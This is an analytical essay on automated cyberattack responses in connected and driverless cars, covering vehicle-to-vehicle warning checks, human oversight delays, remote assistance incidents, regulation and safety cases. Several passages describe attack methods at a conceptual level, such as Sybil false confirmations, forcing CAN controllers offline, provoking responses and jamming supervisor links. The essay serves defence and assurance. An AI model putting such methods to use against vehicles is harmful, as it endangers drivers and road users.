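A car rounds a bend on an empty country road, finds a fallen tree and brakes hard. Its warning reaches a car behind, which can't see round the bend. If something about the message looks odd, perhaps because trees have disturbed the satellite positioning, the rule discards it because no second source has confirmed it. The warning would have been most valuable here, because the following car had no other way to know about the tree.

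A warning that passes every check doesn't need confirmation, so the rule would not silence every sole witness. But one check makes it more likely that a sole witness will need confirmation. In Medam's design, the receiving car sends a message for review if its radar and lidar find nothing at the sender's claimed position. A real car hidden behind a bend or a truck would often fail that check. If bad weather blinds the sensors, the car sends for review every message that contains a position, just when drivers most need warnings and other cars are least able to confirm them.

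Silence from other vehicles is good evidence of a forgery only if they were in a position to see the hazard. Suppose each nearby car has a 50% chance of noticing a real hazard. With ten cars nearby, the chance that none confirms it is about 0.1%, so silence strongly suggests a forgery. With two cars, the chance is 25%. With no cars nearby, silence is certain whether or not the hazard is real, so it isn't evidence either way. The rule treats all three cases the same.

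#### Several false witnesses

The rule also accepts false warnings too easily, because it requires an independent observation but gives no test of independence. An attacker who controls two enrolled devices can send the warning from one and confirm it from the other. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker poses as many vehicles and can supply a false witness with almost no effort. Cars also change their certificates frequently to avoid tracking, which makes it harder to discover that two certificates belong to the same car.

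Medam expects the roadside computer to detect phantom cars by comparing reports with observations from legitimate vehicles. But the rule for urgent warnings, as written, counts only confirmations, so one false confirmation would outweigh ten honest cars reporting an empty road.

A stricter rule might require two confirmations, and Medam's own security analysis at one point describes acceptance after "multiple vehicles" confirm. If two honest cars are nearby and each notices the hazard half the time, the stricter rule would raise the chance of dropping a true warning from 25% to 75%. It would hurt honest drivers more than it would hurt an attacker with many false identities, who would need to use only one more.

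It would be better for the car to weigh reports that contradict a warning as well as those that confirm it, and to drop the warning only if vehicles with a clear view report that nothing is there. Otherwise, the car could partly trust the warning by easing off the accelerator, leaving a larger gap and preparing the brakes. On most roads this is close to a safe response, because the driver loses a few seconds if the warning is false, and the car has already slowed somewhat if it is true.

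Medam's fallback for roads without a roadside computer could include such a measure. The car holds back a suspicious message, applies a "safe default assumption" and exchanges observations with nearby cars. But Medam does not specify what the car should assume about a possible emergency ahead. Assuming a clear road would have the same effect as dropping the warning, while assuming an obstacle would make the car brake, as a forger intended.

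### Attacks that aim for the response

An attacker may target a component only to make the car react. The easiest way to do this may be a clumsy attack that any detector would catch. The alarm is then correct, but the response is what the attacker wanted. So when engineers assess whether a response is acceptable during a real attack, they need to consider attacks meant to trigger that response.

An early example is the CAN rule that an ECU disconnects itself after too many transmission errors, which long predates intrusion responses for cars. The rule is based on the assumption that a unit whose messages keep failing is itself at fault. In 2016 Cho and Shin showed that an attacker could exploit this by making a healthy unit's messages fail until it disconnects, which deprives other systems of its data. Serag and colleagues note that an attacker can do this from a compromised ECU, without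 physical access or special hardware.

Later defences help only in part:

- A unit can stop automatically resending failed messages. This is cheap and slows or prevents many versions of the attack, but newer versions don't depend on resending.
- Varying the identifiers or timing of messages makes them harder to target. This fails against attackers who control the network signal bit by bit.
- A monitor can estimate each unit's error count and report when one is about to disconnect, but it doesn't prevent the disconnection.
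- Extra hardware can isolate a unit or a whole section of wiring. It is expensive, and cutting off a section also removes the healthy units in it.

Serag and colleagues found no defence against this attack that was effective by their criteria, which include wide coverage and reasonable cost. Removing the self-disconnection isn't an obvious solution, because the mechanism protects the network from broken units and defenders can use it too. Some researchers propose forcing a malicious ECU to disconnect so that the others can communicate again. Serag and colleagues warn that it makes no sense to suspend a compromised brake controller that is only attacking the entertainment system.

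Another proposed defence destroys suspicious messages during transmission. Each destroyed message adds to its sender's error count. Successful messages lower the count, so occasional false alarms would matter little, but a detector that kept flagging a healthy unit's messages could force the unit off the network even without an attack.

#### Fooling the detector

Attackers can also try to make harmless messages look malicious. Hossain and Moriano tested this by changing each data byte by at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 255, with full knowledge of one of the detectors. The highest false-alarm rate they produced was 1.8% of the altered messages. They describe the detectors as robust in this respect, which is true compared with the number of attacks that went undetected after similar changes. But 1.8% still came to 746 false alarms, and an attacker needs only one if a single alarm is enough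 to stop the car.

#### Provoking a whole fleet

Identical vehicles tend to react in the same way. Maple, Davies and colleagues (2020) observe in *CyRes* that mechanical parts wear out one at a time, whereas a digital fault can appear in every identical system at once. They also warn that defending against one attack may guarantee the success of another. Their example is rebooting a large fleet while it is in use, which they consider infeasible and probably undesirable. They think that rebooting the fleet before fully understanding the attack would itself give malicious software a way in.

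One proposal is to monitor each response after deployment and withdraw it if the vehicle reacts badly. This is sound advice for a blocked connection, but if a response has stopped a car on a level crossing, withdrawing it may come too late, and doing so will help only if the car can still drive.

### Fixed and self-selected responses under provocation

An attacker who learns what triggers a fixed response can easily provoke it, but engineers can limit frequently false alarms to mild actions. For example, they can have the vehicle discard an expired message on the first alarm, but stop only if there is a second, unrelated sign of trouble and a suitable place to stop.

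Software that selects its own response could do this more flexibly, but REACT, the optimiser that weighs a response's cost against the attack's impact, assumes the alarm is true. Multiplying the impact by the chance that the alarm is true could correct for this. In the invented fleet, that chance is 1 in 701, so with all weights at one, the highest possible impact in REACT would fall from 500 to about 0.7. Only a response with a cost of zero would then be allowed after a single alarm. The prototype also uses only speed to assess the surroundings, so it can't distinguish a car park from a level crossing if the car is moving slowly in both.

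An optimiser that selects responses gives the attacker another target. If it reads the car's speed from the CAN bus, a forged speed could make it permit a more drastic response than it should. A fixed rule with a speed condition has the same weakness, but engineers can see more easily which false reading would trigger it.

REACT randomly varies the weights it uses to score responses, so an attacker who provoked one reaction can't be certain of provoking it again. The people supervising the car may also be unable to predict whether the next alarm will cause a restart or a blocked connection. The protection is lost when one response scores so far above the rest that varying the weights doesn't change the choice, as in one of the two scenarios that Hamad and colleagues tested. In other cases, REACT sometimes chooses a response that another set of weights would have ranked lower, which is tolerable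 only if each candidate is safe by itself.

Choosing each vehicle's response at random protects a fleet better than it protects any one car. If half the vehicles in a fleet of 100,000 restart a component and the other half block a connection, an attacker who wants restarts still causes 50,000. Maple and colleagues propose deliberate differences between vehicles for a similar purpose, so that one attack doesn't affect all of them in the same way. If the manufacturer fixes these differences in advance and records them, its staff can look up how a particular car will react, while an attacker who buys one car learns about only one variant. Engineers have to do more testing, however, to check that every variant responds safely.

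## What a human can supervise, and how fast

If a person checked every response before the vehicle carried it out, many false or provoked alarms would do no harm. The usual objection is that an attack leaves no time for such checks. Medam, for instance, writes that alerting a human operator is "not a viable response" when the vehicle has about 100 milliseconds to act.

### The argument from speed

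The argument for responding without approval has three premises:

1. Some attacks cause harm within a fraction of a second.
2. People are slower than that, and so are the networks that connect them to the vehicle.
3. A response that arrives after the harm is useless.

The conclusion is that nobody can require a vehicle to wait for human approval.

Some attacks cause harm almost at once. A forged braking command takes effect as soon as the brake controller receives it. But a thief who copies location data may need minutes or hours, and a malicious update on a manufacturer's server does nothing to a car until the car installs it. Even in an attack like the one on the Jeep, only the last step is fast. Detecting the intruder's earlier steps gives people time to respond, which a detector at the brakes can't do. People have only the time between detection and harm, so how long they get depends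 on the detector as well as the attack. An attacker can shorten that time by preparing everything quietly and triggering it all at once.

People and networks are slower than the fastest attacks. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay between the company's driverless taxis and the staff who assist them of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore take 300 to 500 milliseconds in transit, and a car at 110 km/h travels 9 to 15 metres in that time. Other companies' averages range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way, with a worst case of 500, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A driver has no network delay but still needs a second or more to react.

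A late response can still limit the harm from an attack that continues or recurs, as many do. The claim that a late response is useless is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It holds only when a single event does all the harm. In Grimm's trial on a model truck, the headlight controller had crashed before the analyst acted, but cutting the connection still ended the attacker's control. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, a response that comes too late for the first may still protect the rest.

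The table gives rough estimates for four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Time until harm | Can a person approve the response? |
|---|---|---|
| **Forged braking command** | Milliseconds | No |
| **Messages that repeatedly crash a controller** | Seconds for the first crash, minutes for the rest | Only for the later crashes |
| **Theft of a driver's location history** | Minutes to days | Usually |
| **Malicious update on a manufacturer's server** | Hours or days, until cars install it | Yes, staff can halt the update |

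The forged braking command takes effect too fast for a person to approve the response during the attack. Even in this case, engineers and an approval authority can approve the response before the vehicle is sold, and analysts can review it after the attack.

Speed also isn't a reason to prefer an autonomous response to a fixed one, which is at least as quick. Hamad and Steinhorst argue for an autonomous response in each vehicle because operations centres are slow, but that only shows that the response has to be local. To justify letting the vehicle choose, they also need to show that engineers can't write good enough rules in advance. They offer some support for this elsewhere, pointing out that a risk assessment from the design stage misses new attacks and takes little account of what the vehicle is doing at the time.

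### Time limits for a suspicious message

The most detailed proposal for dividing up the available time is Medam's design for messages between vehicles, from August 2026. Connected cars broadcast their position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second, so a new message arrives from each neighbour every 100 milliseconds. The design sets limits for three places:

- The vehicle has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, discard it, hold it back or pass it on for review.
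- A roadside computer has up to 50 milliseconds to compare a doubtful message with what other vehicles have observed.
- The cloud has no role in decisions about individual messages, because the trip there and back can take 50 to 200 milliseconds. It improves the detection software over minutes or hours.

The vehicle and the roadside computer together need at most 60 milliseconds, which leaves 40 milliseconds before the next message is due, and no person takes part in the process.

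Medam presents no simulation or measurements of the design, so the figures are targets, and nobody has shown that a vehicle could meet them.

The 100-millisecond deadline is also doubtful, because it is the interval between a car's messages rather than the time within which a car must brake. Medam argues that a threat the vehicle hasn't dealt with by then has already reached the driving software, but that software could wait for a second, consistent message before braking hard. Waiting would add about 3 metres of travel at 110 km/h and might prevent some unnecessary braking. In Europe, 100 milliseconds is only the shortest interval allowed, so messages may arrive less often. The 10-millisecond limit for the vehicle is simply a tenth of the 100-millisecond interval. Medam criticises an earlier system for needing 18 milliseconds, but the extra 8 add only about 25 centimetres of travel at 110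 km/h.

These objections don't make room for a human supervisor, however. Even ten times the interval is only one second.

### Blocking only after a person agrees

Medam notes that no automotive cybersecurity standard sets out what a security system may do without human authorisation. Early deployments might therefore let the vehicle pass suspicious messages on for review on its own, but discard or hold them only in cases that a person has confirmed. Medam accepts that this would add delay and make the system much less effective.

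Given the design's own time limits, the proposal fails for urgent messages, because the vehicle has to do something with the message while the person is deciding. If it acts on a forged emergency warning, it brakes before the person has decided. If it doesn't act, it is holding the message back, which is one of the two actions that were supposed to need confirmation.

The number of messages is also a problem. With 50 connected cars nearby, a vehicle receives 500 messages a second. If its software flags one in 1,000 for human review, someone has to make a decision every two seconds for that vehicle alone. In many cases, the review would also add nothing. For example, the design discards messages with an expired timestamp, and a person would only be checking the same timestamp.

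Human confirmation makes more sense for action against a sender than for discarding one message, because action against a sender affects more people and lasts longer. In Medam's design, the roadside computer can flag a sender's credentials throughout its area, so that every vehicle there ignores the sender's messages. An analyst might have a minute to consider this step while the vehicles handle individual messages by rules that an authority has approved in advance. But even a minute may be too long, because an attacker can switch to new credentials before other vehicles learn that the old ones are invalid.

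### What each supervisor knows

"Human oversight" can refer to people in very different positions, and none of them has all the information needed to judge a drastic response.

| | Knows | Doesn't know | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver** | The road, the traffic and how the car is behaving | What is happening on the vehicle's networks | Brake and steer, if the controls still work |
| **Passenger in a driverless car** | The surroundings and whether something seems wrong | Why the car is acting as it is | Call for help, or get out once the car has stopped |
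| **Remote assistant** | The vehicle's question and the images it sends | Whether its data are genuine | Answer, or suggest a path |
| **VSOC analyst** | Alerts, logs and events from other vehicles | What is around the vehicle at this moment | Activate a prepared response, possibly across a fleet |
| **Designer** | The possible attacks and the test results | When and where an attack will happen | Decide which responses exist and when the vehicle may use them |

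Remote assistants for Waymo's driverless cars answer questions that the driving software sends them, and the software can reject their answers. They don't watch any vehicle continuously, so they will usually miss an attack that the vehicle hasn't noticed.

Seven companies described such arrangements to Senator Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that its assistants can only give information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives. Assistants aren't there to prevent collisions. Specially trained Waymo staff can remotely move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but had never done so outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car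 remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Suppose a detector reports forged steering messages and the proposed response is to stop the car. An analyst may be able to judge whether the alarm is plausible, for instance because the same alarm has come from 300 cars that installed an update that morning. A remote assistant may be able to see that the car is on a level crossing. A good decision needs both pieces of information, but having the two confer takes longer than asking either one. A driver would know about the level crossing immediately but could not judge the alarm.

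Of the people on this list, only designers have time to consider a response that must happen within milliseconds. They do so without knowing where the car will be when the response is triggered, so most of the human judgement about the fastest responses goes into the conditions engineers set for them before the car is sold.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

A supervisor who has the right information may still not be paying attention. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to monitor, which they do badly because nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. People also lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails.

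Later experiments supported the first point. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. People whose automation was consistently reliable missed more of its failures than people whose automation was sometimes less reliable, so good automation can make people worse at supervising it.

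Drivers also need time to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume driving at motorway speed when nothing was urgent. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 60 to 785 metres. Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, but they may not steer well, and in a cyberattack the steering may not respond.

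Drivers would also get almost no practice. At the invented fleet's rate of one false alarm per 10,000 hours of driving, someone who drives an hour a day would see one about every 27 years. Analysts would see many alarms, but 700 would be false for every real one, so an analyst who rejected every proposed response without reading it would be right 99.86% of the time.

Something like this already happens in ordinary computer security. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because they were too busy. They also cite work finding that up to 99% of alerts can be false. These figures come from office networks, and a VSOC might filter its alerts better. But if analysts in the invented fleet ignored the same share at random, no human would look at about 35 of the 52 real attacks a year.

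Industrial operators face both problems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss what the AI misses and forget how to run equipment by hand. False alarms distract them and can lead to further mistakes. It suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against something independent, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. A driver can do this to some extent by looking out of the window, but a VSOC analyst has to depend on data from a vehicle that may be under attack.

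### When the whole fleet asks at once

So far, each supervisor has handled only one vehicle. If 2,000 vehicles need approval at the same moment and 40 staff take two minutes for each, every person has 50 cases. The average wait is 51 minutes, and the longest is 100 minutes. To answer every request within ten minutes, the company would need 400 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

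A manufacturer needs to plan for many requests arriving at once. An attack on a weakness that the whole fleet shares may cause this just when each request is urgent. An attacker could also set off thousands of harmless alarms to keep the staff busy during the real attack.

#### The San Francisco power cut

The best evidence on simultaneous requests comes from a power cut, not a cyberattack. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

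According to a later filing to California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo (2026) recorded 829 of its vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on autonomously, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it.

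Some of the stops happened away from dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic, so the figure overstates the effect of the backlog. But a car stopped in the wrong place can do a lot of harm in two minutes. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The account also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is hard to reconcile with the 829 vehicles in the area and is probably the number of stops.

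The number of requests may have been only one of the problems. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which cars need to reach an assistant. Some of the stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. If staff handle requests in the order they arrive, they could spend time on cars that other cars are still blocking.

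Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo had enough staff. Two months after the power cut, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If all 3,000 cars requested help at once and each answer took ten seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes. But at the March hearing its representatives declined to give the ratio of assistants to operating vehicles, and all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles receive help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the power cut shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

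Waymo's main technical fix was to have its cars request confirmation less often. Staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there enough context to cross more dark signals without confirmation. An internal alert also warns the company of sudden increases in these requests. The change is sensible because the assistants had been answering the same question repeatedly, but it also shows how human approval can be weakened as a safeguard. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and cut them back once they got in the way.

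A VSOC could apply the same idea to attacks. Under Grimm's design, an analyst who has understood an attack can send one command to every affected vehicle, so 2,000 alarms need only one decision. This works well for blocking a server's address but badly for stopping cars, because the analyst can't account for 2,000 different locations in a single decision. The analyst would have to decide about the attack, and each vehicle would have to check whether it was in a safe place to stop.

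#### The stoppage in Wuhan

A comparable stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, many in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day (Reuters, 2026). They did not describe it as an attack. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) adds that passengers were stuck for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles running into some of the cars, though police reported no injuries. Neither report indicates a queue of requests. The case is better evidence that many vehicles can stop together in dangerous places and that getting them moving again can take hours.

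### Attacks on the supervisor's connection

A cyberattack adds a difficulty that neither city faced, because the attacker may interfere with the supervision. The simplest way is to jam the connection. A vehicle that waits for approval then cannot respond, and one that proceeds unless somebody objects will proceed even if the supervisor tries to stop it. An attacker who wants the car to stop could therefore provoke an alarm and jam the connection at the same time, leaving the person on the loop unable to intervene. Engineers have to decide for each response what the vehicle should do when no answer arrives. It can block an internet address without an answer, but a good default for an emergency stop is much harder to find.

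An attacker might also send false answers. Companies protect the connection against this much as Grimm protects commands from the VSOC. According to its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo encrypts the traffic, requires both ends to prove their identity, and gives each assistant's account only the functions for which the assistant has qualified. As a further protection, Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor an intruder with access can drive them remotely.

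Companies also rely on the vehicle to reject bad advice, but this doesn't always work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Nobody had attacked the connection, but a car that acts on an assistant's mistake might also act on carefully chosen false information from an attacker.

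Restricting assistants to advice limits what an attacker gains from the connection, but also what a good supervisor can do. Tesla's staff could move a car off a level crossing at 10 miles per hour, but an attacker who had taken over their tools could move it too. The restriction is probably better for a vehicle that may already be under attack, since its owner can't be sure who is at the other end of the connection.

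### Article 14 and the industrial guidance

The law does not specify how much of this supervision a vehicle needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and bring it to a safe stop. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and autonomy.

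Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's legislators didn't write a similar rule for other systems, so a response in milliseconds could be compatible with Article 14, although the ability to override it would be of little use if the response was over before anyone noticed.

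In any case, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of a type-approved vehicle. Vehicle legislation covers these systems instead, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, into account when it adopts further rules under that legislation. Article 14 may therefore influence what carmakers have to do later.

Roadside equipment is harder to classify. The Act lists safety components used in managing road traffic as high-risk, but a recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Medam's roadside computer looks for attacks, which suggests that it is excluded. But it also determines which emergency warnings reach drivers, and a regulator could reasonably call that a safety function.

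CISA's December 2025 guidance is more direct about human decisions. It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and traffic systems. Under the guidance, operators should limit AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop and be careful with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary and was not written for cars.

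One reason the guidance gives for keeping people involved is that AI systems may be too slow to meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, which conventional automation has long met. This reverses the argument that people should be left out because they are too slow. In a plant, fixed logic can shut a valve at once while AI advises an operator about slower decisions. In cars, fixed rules could similarly handle forged braking commands, while a person approves decisions that can wait a few minutes.

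When its AI stops working properly, a driverless taxi can't fall back on manual control as a plant can. CISA advises plants to define thresholds at which they return to conventional automation or manual control. A plant usually has trained operators who can take over, but a driverless taxi has only a passenger, so its fallback has to be another automatic response.

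## What can be shown to be safe before release

The fastest responses happen too quickly for anyone to approve them while the car is on the road, so engineers and approval authorities have to judge them before the manufacturer sells the car. They do this with an assurance case, which the car industry usually calls a safety case. It is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

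Standards differ on what a safety case has to establish. Koopman and Widen write that under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, companies in practice assess one hazard at a time and reduce each to an acceptable level. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks or examine how one affects another. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the vehicle's total risk, including damage to property. This suits a cyber response better, because a response often lowers one risk but raises another. Stopping the car, for example, makes hijacked steering less dangerous but a rear-end collision more likely. UL 4600 also lets whoever writes the safety case define what counts as safe, so a reader should check the definition before the evidence.

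A safety case for a cyber response can also go out of date quickly. Grimm points out that an attacker may find a new weakness in a component that seems secure today, whereas an estimate of how often a component fails will probably stay right. The public record of automotive vulnerabilities grew by 346 entries in 2022.

### What the argument has to cover

A fixed rule might, for example, cut the car's internet connection for 30 minutes. Engineers have to show that the rule triggers when it should and rarely otherwise. They also have to show that the cut does little harm under every condition where the rule allows it, even after a false alarm. Finally, the car has to return to normal, even if the driver switches it off ten minutes into the cut and starts it again an hour later.

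If the software selects the response itself, engineers need to make the same case for every response it may select, in every condition in which it may select it. Testing only the response it usually selects is not enough, because REACT, the optimiser that weighs costs against benefits, moves to the next-ranked response whenever the car can't carry out the first. If the software also adjusts how it selects responses, the case has to hold after every adjustment it could make during the car's life.

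Hamad and colleagues, who built REACT, rejected an earlier selection method partly because it always had to learn, which they considered unsuitable for cars. They also set aside AI-based methods, partly because of uncertainty about their outputs. REACT still learns, but by a simpler rule.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose engineers write a fixed table with one row for each combination of five attack results, 80 components and four speed bands. It has 5 × 80 × 4 = 1,600 rows. At ten minutes per row, a reviewer would need about 267 hours, or just under seven working weeks. This is tedious but feasible, and a second reviewer could repeat the review as a check.

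REACT has 33 responses, and each failure lowers a response's benefit ratings by one step. A response with a rating of 100 can therefore be at four levels: its original ratings, or one, two or three steps below them. With 33 such responses, there are up to 4³³ settings (about 7 × 10¹⁹). At 30 milliseconds per choice, a small computer would need about 70 billion years to try every setting on a single attack. These figures don't include the random changes REACT makes to its weights.

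The figure is an upper limit because responses with lower initial ratings have fewer levels and many settings lead to the same choice. Only 21 to 24 responses are candidates for any one attack. But even 4²⁴ settings would take the same computer more than 250,000 years to work through.

Most of these settings exist because REACT carries information over from earlier attacks, not because it compares options. If it restored its original ratings after each incident, made no random changes and tried at most three responses per incident, engineers could calculate the whole sequence of responses in advance, as long as the attack and speed band stayed the same and every response was available. A reviewer would have 1,600 × 3 = 4,800 choices to check, which would take about 20 weeks. The car would still compare the benefits and drawbacks of each response, but it would not use anything learned from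 one attack in the next.

### What a proof can establish

In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the program has it for every possible input and setting, so reviewers don't have to examine each setting. For example, they might prove that REACT never carries out an action outside its approved list. If the selection step can only return entries from the list, and the learning step can't add any, the property holds whatever the ratings and weights are.

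Engineers using either of REACT's linear programming methods can also prove that any active response has an assigned cost below the attack's assigned impact. But experts assigned both values, and the proof can't show that those values are right.

Attempting a proof can also expose a mistake. Hamad and colleagues write that lowering the ratings after a failure preserves their order, so a safety benefit rated higher than the financial benefit stays higher. This fails at the bottom of the scale, where a safety rating of 1 and a financial rating of 0 both become 0. The error probably matters little, because the response has almost no benefit left by then.

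A more serious problem is that REACT's cost-minimising method can repeat a failed response endlessly. REACT lowers the benefit ratings of failed responses to prevent this, but that method ignores benefits. When Hamad and colleagues declared every response a failure, it kept choosing the same one. Anyone trying to prove that the car eventually tries something else would have discovered this without running the software.

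The random weights need a similar check. After a success, REACT multiplies each benefit weight by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If it always multiplies the original weight, the result stays within 20% of that original. If it multiplies the current weight instead, ten factors of 0.8 in a row would reduce the weight to about 11% of the original, and ten factors of 1.2 would raise it to about six times the original. The published description fits either version. Engineers could remove the doubt by setting fixed limits in the code and proving that every weight stays within them.

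Many of the properties that matter most depend on more than the code.

| Property | Can engineers prove it for every setting? |
|---|---|
| **The car uses only responses on the approved list.** | Yes, if no other part of the software can add to the list |
| **The car never restarts the brake controller unless the speed reading is zero.** | Yes, if the software always checks the reading |
| **The car never restarts the brake controller while moving.** | Only if the speed reading is also correct |
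| **The response ends the attack.** | No, because it depends on what the attacker does |
| **The response is harmless where the car is.** | No, because the software can't observe everything around the car |

Engineers can include an assumption about the world in a proof, for instance that the speed sensor is accurate to within 2 km/h. They then need separate evidence that the assumption is true, and an attacker may be able to make it false.

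Proofs about learned software are harder but possible. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks, each with 300 nodes, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. A language model that writes firewall rules is far larger, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a sensible firewall rule. It is more practical to verify a small program that checks each rule the model writes.

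### Simulation and attack tests

Engineers have to test what they can't prove, such as whether a restart ends an attack. In a simulator, they can safely repeat dangerous responses, such as stopping a car in front of a truck. But Grimm notes that agents that learn to defend computer networks are still confined to simulated environments and artificial attacks. Vehicle research is only slightly ahead, and the main exception is the two-day Norwegian trial on an uncrewed military vehicle.

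Testing can be useful even when the number of settings is very large. If engineers draw 299 settings at random and none produces a harmful choice, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all settings would. This is true whether there are a million settings or 7 × 10¹⁹. But attackers don't choose settings at random. By keeping an alarm going, an attacker can steer REACT's ratings towards a setting that produces a harmful choice, and if there are 7 × 10¹⁹ settings, almost 7 × 10¹⁷ of them could be harmful even after such a test.

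Attack testing deals with this better because specialists deliberately search for weak points. For response software, they should try to trigger a response and manipulate the learned ratings, as well as get past the defence. If a team finds nothing in two weeks, this shows only that any weaknesses are hard to find in that time, and attackers can keep searching for as long as the car is on the road.

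### A simple monitor for a complex selector

Engineers can also avoid proving much about the complex software. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a system run by a sophisticated controller, with a simpler, well-verified one that takes over before the system leaves its safe range. In a car, the selector would propose a response, and a small monitor would allow or refuse it according to written limits. Engineers could then concentrate their proofs on the monitor and on what happens after a refusal.

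CyberLLM, the 2026 proposal in which a language model plans the response, includes a rule-based guard of this kind. RAIL, which corrects a car's steering and speed commands, also puts a protective layer behind the driving software, but that layer learns from experience, so it would need its own monitor.

Monitors are better at preventing unexpected actions than at dealing with unexpected places. A monitor can block a stop on a level crossing only if it can detect that the car is on one, and blocking the stop may also be harmful if the attack is real. Koopman and Widen observe that engineers have often relied on people, such as pilots, to keep a vehicle within the conditions it was built for. An autonomous vehicle has to do this itself, and it needs an acceptable response when something suddenly forces it outside those conditions. The monitor therefore needs a fallback, and in some places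 every available fallback is dangerous.

The monitor also has to keep a record of the actions it has allowed. Suppose restarting a component takes two seconds, which is acceptable once. If the selector triggers a restart every five seconds, the component is unavailable 40% of the time, although each restart passes the check. A limit of one restart per minute would reduce this to about 3%.

Finally, the monitor's trustworthiness depends on its position in the car. It should run on a separate computer that the attacker can't easily reach, and every command from the selector should have to pass through it. If it reads the speed from the same CAN bus as the selector, one forged message could give both a false speed.

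### Logging choices without carrying them out

Before switching a response on, a manufacturer can run the software in customers' cars and record what it would have done, which is a good way to measure false alarms. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day could confirm a rate below one per 10,000 hours after only three days without a false alarm. For each false alarm that does occur, analysts can check where the car was and whether the response would have endangered anyone.

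The manufacturer would learn much less about real attacks from such a trial. In the invented fleet of 100,000 cars with one attack a week, a sample of 1,000 cars would see an attack about once every two years. The manufacturer could stage attacks on its own test cars, but it would have to guess what real attackers will try.

The log also can't show what effects the response would have had. It may show that the car would have restarted a computer, but not whether the restart would have ended the attack or startled the driver. This is a particular problem for software that learns. REACT adjusts its ratings according to whether a response worked, so a trial in which no response is carried out tests its original settings and not those it would reach later. RAIL would have the same problem because it learns from whether a person takes over after a correction.

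A manufacturer could reduce the problem by activating mild responses first. Blocking one unfamiliar server is fairly safe to try on the road, and the software could continue to log its decisions to make an emergency stop without acting on them.

### What Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes some of this evidence a condition of sale in the countries that apply it. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks documents showing that the manufacturer has taken the necessary measures to detect and respond to attacks. The manufacturer must test whether its security measures work before approval. The authority then has a sample of those measures tested on a real vehicle, focusing on high risks, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own testing was inadequate.

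Testing a sample of cars works well for fixed responses, because a test on one car is good evidence about others with the same software and equipment. If the response software adjusts itself, two cars that were identical when they left the factory may react differently a year later.

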